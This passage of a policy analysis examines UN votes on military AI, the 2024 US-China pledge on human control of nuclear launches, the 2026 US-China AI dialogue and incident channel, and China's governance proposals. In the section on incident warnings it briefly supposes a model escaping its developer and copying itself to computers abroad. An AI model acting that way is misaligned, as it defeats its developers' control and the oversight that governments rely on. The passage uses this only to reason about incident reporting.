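A vote binds a government only if someone penalizes it for changing course. The United States voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and against one in 2025, and no other government appears to have penalized it. It also let the General Assembly create the Global Dialogue, then rejected global governance of AI within weeks.

China's conduct in space is an older example. China regularly voted for the Assembly's yearly resolution against an arms race in outer space, including in December 2006. The United Nations summarises the 2025 version as calling on states with major space capabilities to refrain from actions contrary to peaceful use. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, but denied that it was taking part in an arms race. Other governments protested at the test and the debris it left in orbit,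 but China kept voting for the resolution and developing such missiles.

These cases show that votes do not reliably prevent contrary behaviour. Votes may still have some effect, but nobody records the occasions when a government held back because of an earlier vote. Governments also behave as if votes have some consequences. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine supported the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and abstained in 2024. All six are close to the war in Ukraine, where both sides rely heavily on drones, and they may have wanted to keep their options open. The consequences cannot have been serious, since only Poland abstained again in 2025.

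Voting for a General Assembly resolution can also have legal consequences. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, said in 1996 that Assembly resolutions can sometimes provide evidence that a binding rule exists or is emerging. A government that votes for the same principle year after year makes it slightly harder to deny later that the principle has become law. This may help explain why Washington and Moscow vote against non-binding texts. But such rules usually take many years to form, and a state that objects to one may not be bound by it. They would therefore give little protection to a rival deciding now whether to limit its own AI programme.

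Leaving a treaty takes more effort than changing a vote. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. They had to win approval in their parliaments and give six months' notice, which gave other countries time to respond. The United States did not have to give notice or get Congress's consent to change its vote on autonomous weapons.

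## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement together before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The pledge is narrower and more definite than anything both governments had signed at an AI summit, and it came from the leaders themselves.

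### From refusal to assent

The United States had adopted the principle well before Lima, when the Biden administration committed in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made a similar commitment with the United States that summer. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

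China held back from pledging human control of nuclear launch decisions. When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to work on AI risks but made no nuclear pledge. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks to protest US arms sales to Taiwan. In September it did not endorse the Seoul Blueprint on military AI, which included a nuclear pledge. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms.

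In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan did not answer directly, replying, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

### The American and Chinese versions

Neither leader signed anything, and the pledge appears only in the summaries each government published afterwards: the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and a longer account by a ministry spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

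| Published text | Human control of nuclear use | Risks and safety of AI | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | The leaders "affirmed" the need for it | A need to address risks and improve safety | To be developed prudently and responsibly |
| Main Chinese readout | The leaders "stressed" the need for it | Absent from the agreed points | Absent |
| Chinese spokesperson's overview, less than four hours later | The leaders "affirmed" the need for it | A need to deal with risks and make AI safer | To be developed with a prudent and responsible attitude |

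All three texts contain the phrase "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", so diplomats had evidently settled the English wording. The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" is unimportant. In the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, the clause has no verb of its own and comes at the end of a long sentence on AI governance, after the need for more international cooperation.

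The main Chinese readout, the version most people would read, left out the American points on AI risk and military AI. Beijing accepted those points, since its spokesperson repeated them the same day. It kept the nuclear clause in every version, including the one for readers at home.

### What the clause leaves out

Before a nuclear launch, sensors detect what may be an attack, analysts assess it, and staff present the leader with options and targets. The leader then decides, and officers pass on the order and carry it out. AI could do some of the work at any of these steps. The American, British and French commitment covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, and the Seoul Blueprint adopted this wording. The Lima clause covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

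| Step | Lima clause | American, British and French formula |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing an attack | Not covered | Covered where critical |
| Advice on options and targets | Not covered | Covered where critical |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Passing on and carrying out the order | Unclear | Covered where critical |

The steps before a launch decision can largely determine it. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He could do so because he had a reason to doubt the system and a few minutes to think. Software that combined all the sensor data into a single high-confidence assessment might have left him without that reason or that time, even though the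 Soviet leader would still have made the final decision.

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter so it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step before launch. Perimeter would arguably comply with the Lima clause, because the clause does not specify which human must be in control or how much that person must know.

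### Why outsiders cannot check it

Rivals have no equivalent of the Cold War's seismic sensors and missile inspectors for checking whether humans control launch decisions. In satellite images, a command centre where officers weigh the evidence looks the same as one where they approve whatever the software recommends. A government could switch from one to the other by updating software or changing staff training.

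Inspection is unlikely to solve the problem, even between honest states. To confirm that no machine could start a launch, inspectors would have to examine the networks that connect leaders to their weapons, and what they learned might help their own government cut those connections in a war. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the least monitoring that would deter cheating is probably more than either state could safely allow. A rival might learn of a breach from a defector or a leaked document, but it could not count on either.

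### The case that the pledge was cheap

Neither government gave up anything it is known to have wanted. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. American policy was already stricter than the clause. Siddiqui and colleagues found shared concerns about the reliability of AI systems in documents from both countries. Leaders also have a personal reason to keep control of the decision, since few would want a machine to start a nuclear war on their behalf.

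The pledge carried little risk of punishment either. Biden had nine weeks left in office. When a reporter asked whether Donald Trump's team had given any assurance that it would implement the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." A state that opposed every binding limit on AI could have made the same pledge and received the same favourable headlines.

The pledge may well have been sincere, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants a software error to start a nuclear war. But for the same reason, it is little evidence that either would accept other limits on AI. A government may readily rule out a use it fears and still refuse to restrict uses it hopes to gain from.

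Affirming human control may also have weakened each state's deterrent, because a threat of automatic retaliation can deter an enemy who hopes to win by killing the leadership first. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this reason. The loss is probably greater for China, whose smaller arsenal is more vulnerable to a first strike. It is still slight, because the clause would allow a system like Perimeter and nobody could check whether a state had built a fully automatic one.

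### What China's assent may have revealed

The other reading is based on China's earlier refusals. If Beijing had thought the words empty, it could have said them at Woodside or in Seoul and been praised for it. Its year of holding out suggests that it saw some value in withholding them, perhaps as something to trade. When it agreed, it gave up that value with no obvious American concession in return.

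This changes how much the pledge should affect an observer's estimate of the chance that a state is willing. In the earlier example of 300 willing and 700 unwilling states, a statement that almost all of them would make barely raised that estimate above 30%. Suppose instead that, among states that had refused for a year, 60% of the willing and 40% of the unwilling would then agree to make the pledge. That would be 180 willing and 280 unwilling states, and the estimate would rise to 39%. These figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about how much more likely a willing state is than an unwilling one to change its mind.

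Two facts weaken this reading. First, the text that China accepted in Lima was narrower than the one it had declined in Seoul two months before. Beijing may have objected only to a promise that also covered early warning and advice, not to human control of the launch decision. Second, Beijing attributed its refusal of arms control talks to Taiwan, an issue unrelated to AI. In either case, its view of automated launch may not have changed.

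The timing also fits other explanations. Xi told Biden that China was ready to work with the incoming administration, and conceding a point on which China had little to lose was a convenient way to look constructive during the transition.

China's assent is better evidence on the smaller question of whether the two governments could agree on anything about nuclear weapons and AI. Sullivan said the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds" in these areas, and the two governments had now reached one. The joint form also helped, because each government published the clause itself and its rival can quote it back.

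### The UN vote of December 2025

A year later Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) noted the Lima affirmation and urged other states to make similar ones. It went well beyond the affirmation by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and by urging nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines explaining how they would ensure this.

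The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea and three others voted against it, and China was not among them. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which implies that China abstained.

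The United States opposed a text that cited its own pledge, and China declined to support it. Voting yes would have required little of them in practice. Mexico told the committee handling the draft that the text had no budgetary implications and proposed no new mechanism, according to a United Nations transcript.

Even so, the American vote is poor evidence that the United States wants to automate launches. Britain and France also voted against the resolution, although it cites their affirmation of human control, which is broader than the Lima clause. A government can evidently support human control and still object to other states writing rules for its nuclear command. The Trump administration also objected to global governance of AI. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the administration warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised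 control over the technology when it explained its vote against a companion resolution on military AI.

China's abstention fits the narrow reading of Lima. Beijing had accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Assembly was now asking for human control of the systems around that decision. The request to publish doctrine may have been another obstacle for a government that says little about its nuclear forces. The American delegate accused China of building up those forces "rapidly and opaquely" in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). But abstaining was common, and Japan did so because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI.

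Members voted separately on a paragraph listing the ways AI can fail and on one placing the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. They did not vote separately on the demand for human control or on the reference to Lima. These votes are weak evidence of what the objectors disliked, because a state that means to reject the whole text has little need to single out paragraphs.

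Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not take account of what ensuring human control of nuclear weapons involves. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear weapons states had withheld their support anyway.

### The principle in American law

Congress has been more forthcoming than American diplomats at the UN. In December 2024, five weeks after the Lima statement, Biden signed an annual defence act that included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

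A president cannot repeal a statute alone, so the act constrains the United States somewhat more than a readout does. But a statement of policy carries no penalty. A stronger bill, introduced in April 2023 by Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House, would have barred federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. It did not become law in that Congress. If it had, officials who built such a system would have been spending money illegally, and auditors and congressional committees would have had a reason to look for it.

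Beijing should be careful about reading American legislation as a message to China. Members of Congress who fear an accident would want such a law whether or not they would accept limits negotiated with a rival.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The principle returned at leaders' level two years after Lima. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him putting the agreement in three different ways:

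- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The broadest of these commitments would require a human to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the narrowest would let a general order an offensive and leave the rest to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima clause, because a person who only receives a notification is arguably involved.

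Bessent's interview is an American account of what both leaders accepted. It is direct evidence of what Washington was willing to say in public, but judging Beijing's position requires Beijing's own wording, which was available in Lima. Bessent also had a reason to make the most of the agreement, since he presented it as one of the trip's major achievements and had nothing specific to report on trade.

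The agreement does show that the principle survived a change of American government. Trump had no obligation to keep Biden's pledge, and his administration had rejected much of Biden's other diplomacy on AI. It could have dropped the subject, but it endorsed something that sounds broader. This suggests that the principle is popular with leaders of very different views, though it also supports the argument that they give up little by endorsing it.

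The administration was much less accommodating when others proposed to make such principles binding, and in the same week American diplomats in Geneva opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Nine months earlier, both governments had declined to endorse the principles on military AI adopted in A Coruña, although China's delegate used that summit to explain the country's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Both governments seem willing to state the principle of human control themselves but wary of rules on it that others draft.

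### How the pledge could acquire a price

A natural first step would be a shared definition of human control. The two governments could list the steps of a launch and say what a human must do at each. They might agree, for instance, that no software may originate or authenticate a launch order, and that whoever assesses a warning must see the raw sensor data as well as the machine's conclusion. Agreeing on a definition would still be cheap talk, but without one nobody can recognise a breach, so no audience can punish it.

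Officials could then explain to each other how their procedures meet the definition. Both sides would give up some secrecy, and an unwilling state would have to invent a false account and keep it consistent with what the other side's intelligence services already knew. This lie would be possible but harder to sustain than a sentence in a readout. Published doctrine would make lying harder still, because a government cannot easily train its officers to follow one set of rules and operate by another.

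A treaty on launch decisions would be harder to leave openly than the 2024 statement. In the United States, it would need the support of two thirds of the Senate, and it could require several months' notice of withdrawal. Without verification, however, it would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, because cheating in secret would be no riskier than it is now.

The two governments could avoid part of that problem by limiting something easier to observe than software. Human control means little if a leader has only a few minutes to decide, and one way to allow more time is to store warheads apart from their missiles, as China long did with most of its own. Inspectors could check storage sites without seeing any code. But separated warheads take longer to use and may be easier to destroy, so even a state sincerely committed to human control might refuse.

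## The bilateral dialogue from Geneva to Shenzhen

Before 2026, the United States and China had held only one official round of talks devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi revived the idea two years later, and in September 2026 they turned it into a standing dialogue and agreed to set up the alert channel. Neither step limits what either country may build. But the channel could eventually provide better evidence of intentions than summit declarations or UN votes, because a government that used it to report its own failures would be giving something up.

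| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Talks on safety and risk, with concern about Chinese misuse of AI | Talks on risk and governance, with an objection to American restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Some discussion of shared safety standards | Agreement to hold a dialogue between governments |
| New York, 19–20 September 2026 | A proposal for a "notification mechanism" | A first dialogue on AI within the trade talks |
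| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and humans in military decisions | A call by Xi for coordination on safety and for human control |

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside six months earlier to hold the talks. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so his main job was relations with the United States.

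The two governments' summaries of the Geneva talks suggest that each side wanted to discuss different things. Washington reported an exchange on AI safety and said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods.

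The two governments discussed a second round that August, but it did not take place before Biden left office. There are several plausible reasons. China had suspended arms control talks in July over Taiwan, and by the autumn any understanding with Biden's officials might not have outlasted the American election. Chinese officials may also have seen little point in safety talks that left the export controls in place.

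The lapse is weak evidence of either side's intentions. Neither had promised a second round by a particular date, so neither broke a commitment, and either could have ended the talks by not proposing a time to meet.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had announced nothing similar when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* appeared shortly afterwards. CSIS also noted that the Chinese had given no time frame. Trump's remarks on the flight home suggested that the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond working together on safety standards.

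Beijing gave up nothing by announcing the dialogue first, and doing so made it awkward for Washington to refuse. An unwilling state would have had the same reasons to announce it. Washington's silence in May was a poor guide even to its attitude to talks. A government that wanted to look cooperative would probably have publicised a dialogue it had just agreed to, yet within four months Washington was the one making proposals.

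### New York and Washington, September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Chinese state media said the two men had discussed AI but gave no details.

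Five days later the leaders adopted the idea. The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and Xinhua published Beijing's version the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI match almost word for word. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

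The White House and Chinese texts differ in two ways. According to the White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the next exchange would take place "by" November 2026, while the Chinese text has it taking place "in" November. The White House also calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to use that name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Beijing's text calls it AI throughout. The disagreement is trivial in itself, but it is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

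Because the two texts agree on the channel, neither government can easily deny having accepted it. But they accepted very little, since the texts do not require either side to report anything and an exchange of views can end without a decision. During the same visit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so a government could agree to the channel and still oppose limits.

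### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what Washington wanted from the dialogue. Lawder and Freifeld (2026) covered the speech for Reuters in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Lawder and Freifeld reported no proposal to limit development, and Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

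Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later for about an hour. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC after the meeting. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that both leaders had a strong interest in AI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

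Even this wording may not be exact. BigGo Finance quotes Trump as telling Xi that China has "limitless demand" for farm goods, while *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes him as citing China's "insatiable appetite". Such differences suggest that BigGo Finance translated Trump's remarks back into English from another language.

The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents the need to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control as Xi's view alone. It does report one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, so the omission of guardrails is not simply due to a practice of leaving out agreements. The evidence for an agreement on guardrails is much weaker than for the one on nuclear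 weapons in Lima, where both governments published the same clause.

On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Like Kratsios's speeches, his statement did not rule out guardrails agreed directly with Beijing. But as long as nobody has defined the minimum, Washington could say its existing policies already meet it.

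Trump's remark sounds more favourable than his position in September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But he also had domestic reasons to change his tone, since prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation and his party had just lost the midterm elections. A president with no intention of accepting limits could have offered "minimum guardrails" to satisfy voters.

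It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In a photo caption on 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month. The caption accompanied Gilad Abiri's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, it produced no published text on incidents or testing.

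### Who was sent and what was left out

The state broadcaster CCTV News (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had named He Lifeng and Bessent as the two sides' lead negotiators for the September talks on AI. Both are far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva. Senior negotiators can make concessions that a department head cannot. Sending them would also have been a costly signal, though a modest one, if they had travelled only to discuss AI.

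But both men were already in New York for the eighth round of trade talks, and they discussed AI as part of them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the follow-up work would go through the same trade mechanism. Adding a subject to an existing meeting takes little effort, so their seniority is better evidence of the importance of trade than of either government's commitment to AI safety.

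The arrangement may also explain why it was hard to find out who was responsible. The foreign ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to "the competent department", according to Beijing Daily (2026).

Putting AI in the trade talks lets negotiators offer something in another area in return for a concession on AI, but it also makes their motives harder to read. If Beijing accepts an American proposal on incident reports, it may want safer AI or lower tariffs. An AI concession from Washington would be hard to read too, because Washington wants China to buy more American farm goods.

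The agenda has avoided the most contentious subjects. In May the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the leaders had not discussed controls on chip exports, and Washington tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The published outcomes also contain nothing about how fast or how far either country may develop AI. Military communication is handled separately, and the September outcomes included a promise that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

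Leaving out the hardest questions helps talks continue, as the dispute over restrictions in Geneva suggests. But it also lets both governments attend without having to consider a concession.

### Why a warning costs more than a channel

A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a channel. It needs a telephone number or a secure connection and a few officials, and it may never have to use them. Willing and unwilling states would both want a way to receive warnings from a rival, so accepting the channel does not distinguish between them.

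Using the channel is riskier when the sender is reporting its own incident. Suppose an American company loses control of a model, which copies itself to computers abroad. If Washington told Beijing, it would reveal a failure by a leading American company, and perhaps something about what the model can do and how its developer protects it. Beijing could use the information against American systems or publish it to embarrass the United States. The Chinese government would run the same risks if it reported a failure in a Chinese laboratory.

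A government loses much less by accusing the other side than by reporting an incident of its own. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. Sending such a complaint through the channel carries little risk, and even a state unwilling to cooperate would gladly do it, so only a report of the sender's own incident is a strong signal.

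Even then, the value of an incident report as a signal depends on whether the rival would have found out anyway. Suppose a government loses 5 units in embarrassment and secrecy if it reports an incident, and 12 if it keeps quiet and the rival finds out, because the rival will then suspect it of hiding other things. An unwilling state will report only if the chance of discovery is above 5/12, or about 42%. A willing state also gains 3 from reporting, because a record of candour makes a later agreement more likely. Its net loss from reporting is therefore 2, so it will report if the chance of discovery is above 2/12, or about 17%.

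| Chance that the rival finds out anyway | Willing state | Unwilling state | What a report reveals about the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Stays silent | Stays silent | No reports to judge |
| 17% to 42% | Reports | Stays silent | That it is willing |
| Above 42% | Reports | Reports | Nothing |

The figures are invented, but the pattern would hold for other figures. A rival learns most from a warning about something it would probably have missed.

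The Soviet government's conduct after the Chernobyl accident belongs in the last row. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Concealment had already failed by then, so the announcement was not evidence of openness. AI incidents may be easier to hide, because a model running on rented computers leaves no fallout for other countries to detect. If so, a voluntary report of an AI incident would be stronger evidence of openness.

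Even a warning that reveals nothing about the sender's type can keep the rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. But if American software started attacking Chinese power stations, Washington would call it an accident whether or not it was one. Beijing would have reason to believe the claim only if Washington also sent information an attacker would want to withhold, such as how to stop the software.

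### Staffing, thresholds and a duty to answer

The published texts leave almost all practical details open. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

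Some people in Beijing have thought about these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to work on specific issues in November. It proposes that they define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if a government fails to report. The commentary does not commit Beijing to any of this. A formal proposal from Chinese negotiators for consequences for not reporting would be much better evidence, because the consequences would apply to China too.

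The threshold for reporting an incident determines whether anyone can recognise a breach. If governments need report only "serious" incidents, each can decide that its own were not serious. A more precise rule might require them to report any model that takes control of computers outside its developer's network without permission. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made a fairly specific promise to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The international convention that followed Chernobyl requires states to report accidents that could spread significant radiation across borders, but lets them decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing would probably want a similar exception for military AI, which would exclude some of the most dangerous incidents.

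A reporting threshold can also be too low. If each government had to report every minor failure, important warnings would be hard to find, and the reports could together reveal a lot about how its laboratories work. Even a state willing to cooperate might reasonably refuse such a rule.

Staffing determines whether a warning reaches somebody who can act on it. The US Treasury led the negotiations, but its officials are not the obvious people to assess an escaped model. A serious channel would need technical staff on duty at all hours, with quick access to companies and to the leadership. Their salaries would be a small instalment cost, and each side could check that the other was still paying it by exchanging test messages. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, did this around the clock, so either government would quickly have noticed if the other had stopped staffing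 its end.

Private companies develop the most advanced American models, and the American government can also report only the incidents it knows about. A promise to warn Beijing would be more credible if American law required companies to tell Washington first. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could start building trust and a framework for cooperation while the federal government moved more slowly. But a state government cannot speak for the United States in a crisis.

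A duty to answer matters because the first warning will seldom tell the receiving government enough about which systems are affected and how to contain the problem. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two militaries had lines for this purpose. Without an agreed deadline for replies, silence on the AI channel could mean that nobody was on duty, officials were still investigating, or they had something to hide.

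With all three details in place, a government that concealed an incident would be breaking a definite promise, and its rival could recognise the breach if it found out. Neither side could verify compliance, since neither could search the other's laboratories for unreported incidents, but the promise would still tie their hands more than the September texts do.

It is unclear whether either government has yet warned the other of an incident. The reports of Bessent's speech and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention a warning, but that is weak evidence that none was given, because both governments would have reason to keep one confidential. Secrecy would not weaken the signal, since the rival is the intended audience. In the Berlin crisis, the White House gave private Soviet statements more weight than public ones. But if warnings were kept secret, other countries could not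 judge whether the channel works.

### What each side would lose by walking away

If China openly left the dialogue, it would weaken its claim to be the power that favours cooperation on AI. If the United States left, it would lose a source of information and abandon a channel it had proposed. Either departure would also disturb a wider relationship that Trump and Xi have both invested in. They have agreed on reciprocal tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods on each side and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and neither would welcome a public quarrel over AI.

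These losses would follow mainly from a dramatic exit. A government that had lost interest could instead send junior officials, postpone the next meeting or keep the discussion general. The Geneva talks ended without a walkout, and neither government visibly lost anything as a result. The new dialogue could lapse in the same way, because the September texts set a month for only one further exchange. If it does continue, that will be weak evidence that either government is willing to accept limits, since both have reasons unrelated to AI to keep talking.

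If the channel became useful, each government would have more to lose by leaving. A government that had received several accurate warnings would be reluctant to leave, because its rival could respond by ending them. This mutual benefit can sustain the exchange of warnings without legal penalties, but it would not sustain a limit on development.

### What the talks should be about

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the talks should remain a modest technical exchange, and Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models fits that approach. Such an exchange is attractive mainly because both countries can gain from better tests without trusting each other very far. It also avoids the subjects on which they are most likely to quarrel. But taking part is weak evidence that a state is willing to cooperate, because an unwilling state would also happily join, especially if it expected to learn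 more than it revealed.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wants the dialogue to address the pace of AI development. Negotiating over pace would test intentions more directly, because both countries would have to give up something they value to slow down. Trump has objected that slowing down would help China catch up. That is a strong objection to a unilateral US slowdown, but a much weaker one to a mutual slowdown that each side could verify.

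China would have its own reason for caution, because if both countries froze development at current levels, the United States would keep its lead. Beijing might therefore refuse a freeze even if it would accept limits on fairer terms. Washington might likewise refuse a pause that lasted only until China caught up. By Yoder's reasoning, a proposal about the pace of development would be credible evidence of good intentions only if it did not favour the state that made it.

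Abiri suggests a subject between these two, namely what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging test methods would leave each company free to ignore the results. If both governments required a test before release and let each other check that companies had run it, the requirement would be a modest but binding limit.

Others see the dialogue mainly as a tactic. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defended the talks as a way for Washington to gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

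A government with either motive may also have a real interest in safety. But if officials on each side come mainly to learn about the other, they have reason to ask many questions and answer few. A technical exchange would then give neither side much information. The two governments could guard against this by exchanging equivalent material at the same time, such as the results of the same test on comparable models. A state that had come only to listen would have to contribute something or show that it was unwilling to.

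## China's proposals for global AI governance

While negotiating with Washington, Beijing also made proposals for governing AI worldwide. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 it released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai a year later. China had far more control over the wording of these proposals than over any summit declaration, so they are a better guide to what it wants.

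### Who would have to do what

China's Foreign Ministry published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a short list of principles for all countries, less than two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is longer, with 13 points on subjects including data centres and energy use. On the day the Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, and a vice foreign minister explained its goals that afternoon (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

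| Proposal | What would restrict China too | What would restrict others | Promises of aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | Human control of AI, testing according to risk, prudence with military AI | No exclusive groups, monopolies or coercive measures that hold back other countries' AI | Help for developing countries, open-source technology |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Risk assessment, testing, sharing of information about safety threats | Removal of "technology barriers" | Infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, datasets |
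| WAICO proposal, 2025 | Gradual agreement on shared rules and standards | Fewer barriers to moving "production factors" across borders | Training and access to AI for developing countries |

The passages in the second column would not restrict China much. None of them contains a number, a deadline or a way to check compliance. The Initiative makes the organisations that develop AI responsible for keeping it under human control, and Beijing was already regulating those organisations at home. The Action Plan's point on safety mostly uses verbs such as "explore", "promote" and "advocate". The Action Plan also leaves out military AI, although in the Initiative China had asked "major countries" in particular to be prudent with it.

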